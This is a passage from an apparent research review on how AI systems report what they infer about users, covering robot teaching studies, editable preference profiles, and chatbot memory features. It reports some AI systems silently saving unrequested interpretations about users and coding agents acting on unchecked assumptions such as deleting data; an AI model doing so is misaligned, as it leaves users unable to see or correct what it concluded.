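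In the study, 101 people took turns with a simulated second teacher whose lessons they could not see. The correcting pairs left the learner closer to the true preferences than either no report (effect size 0.30) or the summaries (0.24), though effects of this size are usually considered small. Participants' own lessons improved the learner more with correcting pairs than with no report, but not more than with summaries. Participants had to restate each report in their own words or say they were unsure, so they probably gave the reports more attention than people normally would.

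### Naming the doubt

A robot can also put its doubt into words. In the study with the coffee cup and the laptop, Merker and colleagues had the robot identify its doubts from the demonstrations. If a person is concentrating on keeping the cup upright, its tilt hardly varies between demonstrations. If the distance to the laptop varies widely, the person may have neglected that distance.

How much variation counts as wide depends on the feature, so the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to each feature and demonstrators who ignored it. Suppose a spread like the observed one occurs in 40% of simulated cases where the demonstrator ignored the laptop and 5% of cases where they attended to it. If the two were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives an 89% probability that the person ignored the laptop. A language model screens out features that most people would consider irrelevant,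 such as the distance to an apple.

The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on that distance. It treats these as good evidence about the laptop and weak evidence about everything else, and does the reverse with the original demonstrations.

In the comparison of 12 teachers, only naming the feature improved the robot's performance, and the gain depended on how the robot weighted the demonstrations. Without that weighting, the gain of 0.021 became a loss of 0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When every condition used the weighting, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. So the explanation seems to have helped more by giving the robot grounds to assume what the person was attending to than by improving the demonstrations.

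The explanation changed what people tried to teach. Most said they had emphasised the named feature, while those who had only watched the robot often picked the wrong one. But people given the explanation also became less consistent about the other features. When the robot asked about its distance from people, the spread of participants' average distances from the laptop was more than three times what it had been without guidance.

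The wording also caused confusion. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than they otherwise would have. Others kept as far away as possible. The robot had named the feature but not its current belief about it. A fuller report, such as "I think passing 10 cm from the laptop is fine, but I'm not sure", might have prevented the confusion.

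The researchers supplied the right feature in this study, but a robot relying on its own diagnosis could miss a problem. If the laptop never moved and the person's natural path always passed 10 cm from it, the distance would hardly vary. The robot would probably assume the distance was deliberate and ask nothing.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two movements. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones don't matter. Most of its uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain tends to select pairs of movements that differ in those features. The robot also names the feature before it asks, which should make people less likely to misread the question.

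Twelve people answered ten questions per task. The robot learned better when it discarded the unreliable inferences or named the feature, and best when it did both. When it named the feature, participants found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, and they rated their workload at about 17 out of 100, down from 25. They did not significantly prefer these questions, though, and one participant liked balancing the features without direction.

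The researchers again supplied the correct diagnosis, and a simulated demonstrator gave the flawed initial teaching. In their simulations, a wrong diagnosis made the robot discard something it had learned correctly, and it performed worse until further answers let it recover. Directing people to a single neglected feature for too long also did harm, because their answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others.

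### Clarifying questions from language models

Language-model assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before answering. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how such questions affect the way people check the answer. The researchers gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three firm requirements. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each participant then saw three responses, two of which broke one of the requirements.

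For the smart lock, the assistant might ask whether the user would rather install it themselves or have someone else do it. A faulty response could follow the user's answer but miss the requirement to install the lock within a week.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They spent less time reviewing the responses, requested fewer changes, and more often accepted responses unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to miss an unmet requirement if it concerned something the assistant had asked about. A question about installation apparently led people to assume that the assistant had handled installation correctly.

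The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the questions, because the responses that followed them also matched people's preferences better. The planted mistakes violated written requirements and weren't wrong inferences from people's answers. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about treating questions as reports. A question shows what the assistant was unsure about before the user replied, but not what it concluded from the reply. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the user has presented something but hasn't yet seen evidence that the assistant understood it. A robot that asks a series of revealing questions partly makes up for this, because each new question reflects the earlier answers, but an assistant that asks twice and then acts doesn't.

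Systems also differ in when they ask. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues argue in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) that choosing questions by information gain can favour ones irrelevant to the task. An email assistant might learn a lot by asking how a user likes to format lists, but the answer makes no difference if the email has no list. Their assistant instead estimates how much an answer would improve the outcome and subtracts a penalty for asking.

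Suppose the right draft is worth 10 to the user, the wrong one is worth 4, and asking a question subtracts 1. If the assistant is 50% sure, writing immediately is worth 7 on average, while asking first and getting a reliable answer is worth 9. At 90%, writing immediately is worth 9.4, so the assistant should not ask. If the user can fix a wrong draft with a remark that also subtracts 1, writing immediately is worth 9.5 even at 50%, because the user needs to make the remark only half the time.

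On a set of household planning tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. Language models played the users, so we can learn little from the result about whether people would notice a wrong inference. But when corrections are easy to make, a finished draft could well be a better report than a question, since it shows what the assistant concluded rather than what it was unsure about. Asking fewer questions also annoys users less.

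### Errors that no question reaches

Many systems don't ask even when they have reason to. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models requested fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models rarely asked for clarification when answering questions they could recognise as ambiguous. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, the most common failure in single-turn tasks was to write code based on a likely assumption without checking it. An agent told to "clean up" data might delete every row with a missing value.

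In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of 31 people using AI agents, one participant asked for slides and got mostly photographs. The participant concluded that the agent had assumed they were an expert on bats. A remark from the study describes the problem well: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it".

Training systems to ask more often would help when they have doubts, but not when they are confidently wrong. For example, the email assistant is 98% sure that the user wants short emails. It calculates that another question about length would gain about 0.04 bits of information, less than a tenth of what it would gain if it were undecided. It can't choose a question to test for formality, because formality isn't one of its features. Weighing the benefit of an answer against the burden of asking doesn't solve this, since the calculation relies on the same mistaken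 belief.

A revealing question could accidentally expose a confident error. If the robot in the sorting task had settled on the wrong cup, both of its options might show that cup, and an attentive person could notice. But the person would have no good way to object. In the studies by Habibian and colleagues, people could choose either movement or answer "I don't know". The researchers' choice model treats "I don't know" as a sign that the two movements are about equally good, so a robot using that model would not learn from this answer that both were wrong.

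## Does stating each inference in words let people correct it?

Stating an inference in words lets people reject it. Someone who reads "I think you want the blue cup" can say no. Merker and colleagues tested a robot that reported only its uncertainty. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran the closest test so far of reporting each inference. After every choice a person made, their system stated three inferences, let the person edit them, and used the edits to predict later choices.

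### From choices to named preferences

The preference model in this work describes each option with 4,096 numbers from a language model. A standard model would learn a weight for each number, but the numbers have no names, so the weights would mean nothing to a user. The researchers therefore had a language model look for a small set of qualities that people could recognise.

They gave the model 100 pairs of options, such as two films, and asked for five reasons to choose each option. The reasons had to be general tastes, such as a liking for slow-building tension, rather than remarks about a particular film. The model merged the reasons into about 50 themes, then condensed the main ones into ten named dimensions. These included humour, action and emotional depth for films, and privacy, efficiency and adherence to tradition for moral dilemmas.

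The system then had to link each name to the 4,096 numbers. For each dimension, the language model compared pairs of options, for example by picking the funnier of two films. It compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded results that changed with the order. They converted the remaining results into a humour score for each film, then used regression to find the weighted combination of the 4,096 numbers that best predicted the scores. This combination is called a direction, and a film further along the humour direction should be funnier.

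When someone picks a film, the system calculates how much it differs from the rejected one on each dimension. It turns the three largest differences, relative to each dimension's range, into statements. The wording depends on the size of the difference, and for films it ranges from "prefer to skip" through "aren't into", "are indifferent to" and "like" to "love". Someone who picks a much funnier film might read that they love humour.

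### How an edit enters the model

One group of participants could keep or remove each statement. Another could re-grade it, for instance from "love" to "aren't into". A statement that someone keeps or re-grades counts at the value of its grade, and one that they remove counts as zero. For each dimension, the system averages these values over all the times it showed that dimension. The averages form a prior, a first guess at the person's weights, which the system scales to be as large overall as the weights it would learn from the choices alone. It then looks for the weights θ that minimise

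misfit to the choices + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − prior‖²

The misfit is smaller when the weights make the person's choices more probable. The λ term keeps the weights from growing too large, and the μ term pulls them towards the person's edits.

For the user who picked a short formal email over a long casual one, the model gives shortness and formality a weight of about 1 each when λ is 0.12 and there are no edits. If the user then removes "You like short emails" and keeps "You like formality", the scaled prior is 0 for shortness and 1.41 for formality. With μ = 1, the fitted weights become 0.15 and 1.41. The model's predicted probability that the user would choose a long formal draft over a short casual one rises from 50% to 78%.

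With μ = 0.1, the weights would be 0.61 and 1.25, and the probability only 65%. The user has rejected the statement about short emails, but the model would still give shortness about half as much weight as formality. The user can't see this on the screen, because μ is a setting the designers choose.

### What the edits improved

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and one with 449 people choosing films. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses for both. Each person made 20 choices and was randomly assigned to keep or remove statements, to re-grade them, or to see none. To measure accuracy, the researchers hid one choice at a time, fitted the model to the rest, and checked whether it predicted the hidden one. They did this for every participant with and without the edits.

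The table shows how many percentage points the edits added. The "tuned" column uses values of μ and other settings that the researchers chose after the experiment and tested only on people whose data they hadn't used to choose them. The "live" column uses the settings from the experiment itself. The last column shows how strongly people preferred the profile that included their edits, on a six-point scale where positive numbers favour that profile.

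| Experiment and type of edit | Accuracy gain, tuned | Accuracy gain, live | Preference for edited profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 | +1.8 | +0.47 |
| Dilemmas, re-grade | +2.3 | +1.1 (not significant) | +0.64 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) | +1.07 |
| Films, re-grade | +2.6 | +0.5 (not significant) | +1.37 |

The tuned results suggest that people's edits contain information about their later choices, though not in every case, but three of the four gains in the live results could be due to chance. The live settings gave the edits more weight than was best for prediction, especially with films. The best settings also differed between dilemmas and films, so the researchers recommend a pilot with about 50 people before using the method on a new subject.

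Much of the system's accuracy did not depend on editing. In the groups that saw no statements, a model restricted to the ten named dimensions beat one restricted to ten random directions by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. Random directions are easy to beat, but the named dimensions also did at least as well as the ten directions that capture the most variation between options. Using qualities that people can read therefore didn't reduce the model's accuracy here, which is a point in favour of reports even when nobody edits them.

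Edits helped most when the system had seen few choices. In both experiments, the model with edits started well ahead of the one without, and the two converged as choices accumulated. In the formula, each new choice adds to the misfit term, while the prior remains a single term of fixed strength. An early edit can therefore settle which of several explanations the model adopts, but later choices gradually outweigh it. An edit would stay useful for longer if later choices never distinguished between the explanations, as when every email is both short and formal.

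These comparisons hold the number of choices constant but not the effort. Someone who reviews three statements after each of 20 choices makes 60 extra judgements, and might have taught the model as much by making more choices in that time.

Real edits also helped less than simulated ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people who reported their preferences honestly but made a mistake one time in ten. With the live settings, re-grading by simulated people added 5.7 points on dilemmas, compared with 1.1 for real participants. The simulated conditions were favorable, because the simulated people cared about only two or three qualities, all of which were among the ten dimensions. The researchers also suggest that real people may consistently overstate or understate how much they care about certain qualities. One of the dimensions for dilemmas was "moral integrity", whose low end was labelled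 "Low Integrity", and few people would say they care little about it.

### Why people liked a profile that predicted no better

After their 20 choices, participants saw two profiles of their preferences as bar charts, one fitted with their edits and one without. The profiles appeared in random order, and participants were not told which was which. They preferred the edited profile in all four cases. The people who kept or removed statements about films preferred it by 1.07 points, a larger margin than in either group that judged dilemmas, although their edits had not improved the model's predictions of their choices.

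The live results widen this gap, because the profiles on screen used the live settings. On films, neither type of editing reliably improved accuracy at those settings, yet both groups clearly preferred the edited profile.

Participants probably preferred the edited profile partly because it resembled what they had just said about themselves. Someone who had removed "You love humour" four times would see a shorter bar for humour and recognise the result. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that tastes in films may be easier to put into words than moral priorities, which could explain why the preference for the edited profile was about twice as strong with films.

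The participants may still have been right. They were choosing which film they would rather watch right now, which depends on mood as well as taste, so their edits might describe lasting tastes that 20 choices don't capture. The experiment can't settle this, because its only records of what people wanted are their choices and their edits.

Asking people whether a profile looks right is a weak test of whether their corrections worked, and asking about specific predictions may be no better. Participants also rated one prediction from each model, on pairs where the two models usually disagreed. Those who had kept or removed statements about films rated the edited model's prediction 0.70 points higher than the other model's.

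### A statement about one choice

The system computes each statement from the latest choice alone, before it fits the final model, so a statement that looks like a conclusion about the person may not match the final model. Suppose someone picks the more serious film 19 times and then picks a comedy. The screen may say that they love humour, while a model fitted to all 20 choices would probably indicate the opposite.

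Showing the statement right after the choice is a sensible way to collect information, because people probably still remember why they chose. It works much like asking them "Was it the humour?" But someone might remove the statement because they like humour in general but picked this film for its plot, or because they don't like humour at all, and the system records a zero in both cases. A person who dislikes humour can express that only by re-grading. This may be why re-grading helped with films and removal did not, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

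Even a participant who carefully checked all 60 statements would not have seen what the model had concluded overall. The profile at the end showed this, but participants could only compare it with another profile, not correct it. A system could show provisional statements after each choice and, from time to time, a profile that people could edit. The profile would have to be short enough to read.

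### How much to state at once

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), a follow-up to *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared several ways of explaining a reward function to people. Stating the reward directly helped people understand it regardless of how many features it had, but they found full or nearly full information more work. Abstractions, which group related features, were the next most effective. When there were many features, abstractions also reduced the workload, and people rated them better.

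An email assistant might have learned four preferences, giving short sentences a weight of 1, short paragraphs 0.8, emoji −0.8 and exclamation marks −1. If it reports only the average, which is 0, the mean squared error is 0.82. Two statements, "you like brevity" at 0.9 and "you dislike exuberance" at −0.9, reduce the error to 0.01. Listing all four preferences removes the remaining error but doubles the number of statements to read. The grouping matters as much as the number of statements. If the assistant grouped short sentences with exclamation marks and short paragraphs with emoji, both averages would be 0 and the error would return to 0.82.

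*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) tested this trade-off with a grid of 25 squares, each worth a different reward. Participants saw a map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions, then ranked features by importance and drew the best path they could. The more the map distorted the true rewards, the worse they did on both tasks. More detailed maps felt like more work when the rewards were scattered at random, but the link was not significant when the rewards varied smoothly. Some maps grouped squares in ways unrelated to reward, such as vertical strips, and these were less informative at the same level of detail.

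*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) concluded from a wider series of experiments that the right abstraction depends on the subject, the situation and the user. A list of weights may also not be enough on its own. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* studied 124 people watching an AI play a strategy game, and found that bars showing the rewards the AI expected significantly improved understanding only when combined with maps of what the AI was attending to.

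The grid study tested whether people can understand a reward function that researchers had chosen. Its participants had no preferences of their own at stake and nothing to correct, so the study is good evidence about whether people understand a stated inference, but not about whether they can correct one.

### Descriptions that users can rewrite

Ten graded dimensions can't express a preference such as "keep it short, unless it's bad news". Language-model assistants can instead store a description in ordinary sentences. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes PRELUDE, a framework in which a model uses someone's revisions of its summaries and emails to adapt its later drafts. Of the algorithms compared, the one whose drafts needed the least editing retrieved examples from similar contexts and inferred the person's preferences in a separate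 step before writing.

That separate step produces text that an assistant could show to the user. Suppose a user deletes the greeting from a draft, and the assistant notes "prefers emails without greetings". The user might have deleted it only because the recipient was a close colleague. If the assistant shows the note, the user can add "to close colleagues", which corrects every later email. Otherwise, the user will have to put greetings back by hand until the assistant infers the condition.

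*Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) adds that people can take a written profile from one service to another, whereas a list of learned numbers is meaningless outside the model that produced it. A music service could use a film service's description of someone's tastes to make its first recommendations. It would also receive any errors in the profile, so it is more important that someone reads it.

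The effect of editing a written description is harder to predict than the effect of editing one of the ten dimensions. The dimensions enter a formula, so the designers can calculate what an edit will do. How strongly a sentence in a profile affects the output depends on the model, and the user can find out only by watching later drafts. There is also little evidence on how well people correct such descriptions. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) analyses several ways of learning from people's revisions and finds that none is always best, but it leaves a study with human users to future work. The method must also not demand too much of users. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* warns that asking people to write summaries from scratch, so that the system can infer more from them, would probably make the experience worse.

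An assistant can also state its understanding of a single request before it starts, for example "a short, formal email declining the invitation". The user can then correct a misreading before the assistant writes a draft. But if the user replies "not so formal", the assistant still has to guess whether that applies to the next email. Showing a saved description, such as a profile or one of the memories that chatbots now keep, lets the user settle that question too, which is the main reason to show one.

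### What is hard to put into words

All of these methods assume that people know what they want well enough to correct a statement about it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. People made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reports and the weights that best fitted the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

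These results are more encouraging for editable statements than the long tradition of research on people's ignorance of their own motives would suggest. Some of the accuracy came easily, because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, but the correlations remained high when those people were excluded. Participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which users of an email assistant normally don't.

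Individuals' accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measures that Morris and colleagues collected, including a questionnaire about self-insight, reliably predicted it. A system therefore can't just give more weight to corrections from people who say they know themselves well. It could compare each person's edits with their later choices and set μ accordingly, though it would need a fair number of choices.

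People were much worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% identified their method correctly. Some people weigh all the attributes, while others use shortcuts, such as looking only at the most important one. Only about 40% of participants had used a weighted sum, the form that Wojtowicz and colleagues assume. Someone who chooses a home by location alone might truthfully agree that they like large kitchens, but that wouldn't help predict which home they will pick.

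Writing style is another difficult case. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) compares written descriptions of a person's preferences with examples of that person's writing. Using both improved results by up to 9% over examples alone, so the descriptions evidently added something the model hadn't picked up from the examples. But a writer's rhythm may be obvious from three emails and hard to describe in a profile, so a user who approves the profile has not necessarily approved everything the assistant will imitate.

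The qualities people want from a chatbot may also be harder to name than tastes in films. Wojtowicz and colleagues found 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, depth and practicality, but together these captured only 6% of the variation between responses. For films and for dilemmas, ten dimensions captured about 15%. The chatbot dimensions also overlapped more, so a user might change much the same thing by lowering "depth" as by raising "conciseness". This is only weak evidence, because some of the variation the dimensions missed may not matter to anyone.

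A person and a system may agree on a word but mean different things by it. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (2025) found that one small, now old language model produced more harassing text when asked to make its writing "witty", and another wrote dishonest articles when asked to be "enthusiastic". A user who likes witty emails would keep the statement "You like witty emails", but an assistant that misinterpreted "witty" in this way would still write emails the user didn't want.

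Wojtowicz and colleagues reduced this risk by training the participants. Before the main task, each person did five practice rounds, judging which of two options had more of some quality, and the screen showed whether they agreed with the system's scores. People therefore learned what the system meant by "emotional depth" before they edited any statement about it. An assistant could get a similar benefit by attaching an example to each statement, such as a sentence from the user's emails that it counts as witty.

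## What do AI assistants tell users about what they remember?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot carry information about their users from one conversation to the next by storing it as text, for example "is vegetarian" or "works as a nurse". When the user later asks something, the system selects stored text that seems relevant and adds it to what the language model reads before answering. Saving a memory changes only the stored text, not the model itself. This makes a memory update unusually easy to report, because the system has usually put its inference into words already and the company only needs to show them.

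### Facts and interpretations

Suppose a user writes, "I'm vegetarian. Can you make this recipe shorter?" The assistant might save "is vegetarian", which the user said, and "dislikes long answers", which it inferred. But the user may have wanted a shorter recipe only because they were reading it on a phone while cooking.

Anyone with the transcript can check a memory entry such as "is vegetarian" against it, and the main risk is that the entry goes out of date. But only the user can judge whether they dislike long answers, because no one else can tell for sure from the transcript.

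If the assistant shows a notice that reads "Memory updated", the user can't tell from the notice which entry the assistant saved, because the same notice would appear after either entry or both. In Clark and Brennan's terms, it is an "uh huh". The user may assume that the assistant stored their diet, the obvious thing to remember, and never learn about the other entry. The notice is still a useful reminder to open the settings, provided that the settings show the saved text.

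An assistant could save only what happened, such as "asked for a shorter version of a recipe", without interpreting it. That record is accurate whatever the user's reason for asking, and later requests might show whether the user likes brevity in general. But the assistant would then have to interpret the record each time it answered, and the user would not see the interpretation.

### What each assistant shows

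According to the companies' help pages, all four chatbots can remember things that users didn't ask them to remember. They differ in how much of this users can see. Features also vary by plan and region.

| Assistant | What it remembers without a request | Notice when it saves | What the user can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Details from past chats, files and connected apps | None described | A summary that may omit details |
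| Claude | Topics that come up in a chat | For sensitive topics only | Every saved topic |
| Gemini | Details from past chats and connected apps | None described | Entries the user asked it to save |
| Copilot (work accounts) | Details that seem important, and inferences from past chats | "Memory updated" | Saved entries, but no list of inferences described |

ChatGPT used to rely on a list of separate memory entries, which it wrote during conversations. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes the current system, in which a background process reads many past chats and combines what it finds. The process can update facts that go out of date, for example by changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But the text now changes while the user is away, and the user sees only a summary of it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*,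 both the summary and the list of sources that sometimes appears below an answer may leave things out. A user who finds nothing wrong in either still can't rule out a wrong inference.

Some users rely on the exact wording of their saved memories. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asks for a way to pin entries so that the system can't rewrite or merge them. The worry is reasonable, because a later rewrite might shorten a corrected entry such as "wants short emails to close colleagues" to "wants short emails" and bring back the original error. Users can return to the older list of saved memories where OpenAI offers that option.

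Claude's memory is closer to that older list. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves topics as the user chats, and that the user can open, edit or delete every one. Claude can also search past chats, and the search is visible in the conversation. By default, Claude saves nothing about sensitive subjects such as health or religion. If the user allows it to save these topics, a notice appears each time it saves one. Claude doesn't save them in older versions of the mobile app because those versions can't display the notice.

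These notices do more for privacy than for accuracy. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy. A user who has mentioned an allergy will get a notice about something they already know. A memory such as "dislikes long answers" is much more likely to be wrong, but it would be saved without a notice because it isn't sensitive.

Gemini's list has a similar weakness, because users supply its contents themselves. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* covers entries that users type in or ask Gemini to save, such as "Remember that I don't own a car", which they can then read and edit. Gemini also draws on past chats and, if the user connects them, on Gmail, Google Photos and other services. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* includes "personalized insights" among the content Gemini generates, but Google's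 help pages describe no list where users can read them.

In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google acknowledges that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a user loves golf, when they go there only for their son. The user can tell Gemini, "I don't like golf", but they would first have to discover the assumption, probably from an unwelcome suggestion. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain the information it used. The label that marks answers based on saved info can also appear by mistake.

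Microsoft says on one help page that Copilot for work asks users before saving something that seems important, but on another that it saves key information automatically. Users can read and delete the saved entries. Copilot also stores details that it infers from past chats, and employers may have a better view of these than the employees they concern. Microsoft tells administrators that they can search both saved and inferred memories with its legal-discovery tools. People with personal accounts can see what Copilot remembers by asking it "What do you know about me?" Microsoft suggests asking again to confirm a change, but this check is reliable only if Copilot answers accurately.

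Coding agents, which write and run software for a developer, can keep their notes in ordinary files. Reece (2026), a developer, calls the memory of OpenAI's Codex "fairly transparent" because it consists of text files. A developer can open these files, correct them and use standard change-tracking tools to see what the agent has added. But developers don't have to check the notes, which can also contain the agent's interpretations. If a developer rejects a change because it relies on one badly maintained library, the agent might note "avoid new libraries" and follow that rule for months.

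### Removing a wrong inference

Deleting a wrong entry doesn't always remove the information, because its source may remain. In ChatGPT, the option "Don't mention this again" reduces later references to something but leaves the source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete the entry, the chat where they first shared the information, and any other copies. In Claude, an edit to a topic applies to every later conversation, but deleting a chat doesn't delete the entries that came from it.

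In instructions from March 2026, Google tells users who want to remove information from Gemini to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. The parent at the golf course would have to disconnect their photos. In Copilot, switching off personalisation from chat history deletes everything it inferred from those chats, right or wrong, but the inferences come back if the user switches the setting on again within 30 days.

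Instructions like these work better for facts than for interpretations. A user can probably find the chat in which they named a former employer. But an interpretation such as "Dislikes long answers" might come from a dozen chats in which they asked for something shorter, and they may want to keep those chats. Telling the assistant that it is wrong is easier, but the assistant may then weigh the correction against the old evidence, much as the preference model of Wojtowicz and colleagues weighed people's edits against their choices.

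### What ChatGPT had saved

Two groups of researchers have examined memories from real ChatGPT accounts, both under the older system of separate entries. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data through their right of access under European privacy law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of these users, along with the message before each entry. The researchers searched those messages for commands such as "remember", "save" and "note that". They found commands before only 84 entries (4%), and found none from 40 of the 65 users.

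Keyword matching can miss requests. For example, "From now on, keep it short" contains none of the paper's trigger words. Those words are also all English, although 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) dealt with part of this problem by searching for commands in four languages and allowing for misspellings. They still found no command before 95% of the 7,051 entries, which came from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

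The choice of keywords or countries is unlikely to explain both results. They also fit poorly with OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, which defines saved memories as details that users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. But users didn't necessarily object to memories they hadn't asked for. Someone who mentions being vegetarian while asking for recipes may be glad not to have to repeat it.

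Dash and colleagues also measured how closely the entries followed what people had said. Their headline result, that on average 84% of an entry's words appear somewhere in the user's history, is a weak test. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The words almost match, but the participant might have been making a playlist for a friend.

For a more informative measure, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate how well the history supported each entry. It rated 77% of the entries as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Two of the researchers also rated a sample of 50 entries and agreed with the model about 94% of the time. The 65 people had about 32 entries each on average, so at these rates the average person would have about three entries that were weakly supported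 or unsupported.

Some of those three may be accurate, because the model didn't have access to files that users had uploaded. But the history it was given included earlier memories, so a wrong entry could count as support for a later one. The ratings also measure support rather than truth, and only the participants could say how many entries were wrong. When someone asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy, ChatGPT recorded that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet, which follows from the request. "User likes Nirvana" doesn't follow from the participant's question, but it may well be true.

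A memory entry often drew on more than the latest message. On average, only 47% of an entry's words appeared in the message that triggered it, so a notice next to that message could mislead the user about where the entry came from unless it also showed the text.

About half of the entries recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a wish or a goal. Roughly one entry in 14 recorded an emotion, for example that a user "has been feeling lonely at times". Such an entry may be accurate when written but misleading a month later. Zaman and Hoque object that ChatGPT turns passing conditions into lasting traits. In one of their examples, which they altered to protect the user's privacy, an entry records "a persistent dry cough". They give examples rather than a rate, and they classified fewer than 2% of the entries as mainly about symptoms. Still, the problem may be difficult to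 fix. OpenAI's new system can revise an entry about a trip because trips end on a known date, but a low mood has no known end date.

Researchers may struggle to repeat these studies on the new system. As far as Zaman and Hoque could tell in September 2026, ChatGPT's data export no longer contained the memory entries.

### What users notice and want

The donated data don't show whether anybody saw a notice. Zaman and Hoque tried the older system themselves and found that "memory updated" did not appear every time ChatGPT saved something, so users couldn't assume that ChatGPT had saved nothing when they saw no notice. A reply such as "I'll remember that" doesn't prove that ChatGPT has saved something, either.

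For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, all under 30, about how they thought memory worked. Some believed that an assistant remembers things only within a single chat. A user who believes this might start a new chat to escape a misunderstanding, but a misunderstanding saved to memory would carry over. Others thought memory meant training the model on their conversations. They were wrong, but their worry had some basis, because OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts for training unless the user opts out. Several people said they didn't understand the feature, and one was unsure whether it existed.

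People who don't know that a profile exists won't look for it, however clearly the settings display it, which is a good reason to show each entry in the chat. Zaman and Hoque propose a short message that contains the saved text, with buttons to undo or edit it, though they have not tested the idea. When the entry is an interpretation, the message could also include the evidence, as in "Dislikes long answers, because you asked for a shorter recipe," so that the user can see that the conclusion rests on a single request.

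The people Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted more than this. They wanted the assistant to ask for consent before creating a memory, let them edit and delete what it had saved, and give them control over what it inferred. They said this in interviews about privacy, and they might feel differently after repeated requests for consent. The study had 18 young participants, so it can show what kinds of misunderstanding occur but not how common they are.

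### A correct entry in the wrong place

Even a user who checked every memory entry could get poor answers because of an accurate one. Google calls this "tunnel vision". The trade publication MediaPost gives the example of someone who loves coffee shops and asks Gemini to plan a trip to Australia. Gemini may rely too heavily on that preference. A user who reviewed the entry would have kept it, since it is correct. They could limit it by adding "when I'm looking for somewhere to work", but few people will foresee every situation in which a preference shouldn't apply.

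The answer may be a better place to catch this kind of mistake. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a trip to Singapore, and for the first night ChatGPT favours restaurants that take reservations over hawker centres, the city's street-food halls, because the user dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI presents this as a success, and it may be one, but many visitors would put up with a cramped table for the food. Because ChatGPT gives its reason, the user can object. If it had left out the hawker centres without saying so, someone who had never been to Singapore might not have known anything was missing.

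Companies also offer some control over where a memory applies. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, so a preference about legal documents needn't affect a birthday invitation, and ChatGPT lets users mark a source as not relevant. Gemini can regenerate a personalised answer without the personalisation, so users can compare the two. If a travel itinerary includes coffee shops only in the personalised version, memory is probably the reason, though language models vary their answers anyway, so memory won't account for every difference.

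## Can overseers read what feedback did to a large model?

A saved memory is a sentence that a user can open and delete. Developers also use people's ratings and choices to train the model itself. This training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, most of them by tiny amounts, and none has a label such as "likes short emails". The people who most need to know what the model learned are usually the developer's own staff, acting as overseers, and they have to infer it from the training data, the model's behaviour or its internal activity.

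### What one example does

The email assistant had a short list of candidate preferences and a probability for each, so "what did it infer from this choice?" had a clear answer. A large network has no such list, so the question could mean "how did the model's behaviour change when it trained on this example?" or "how would the finished model differ if the example had never been in the data?" The two answers can be very different.

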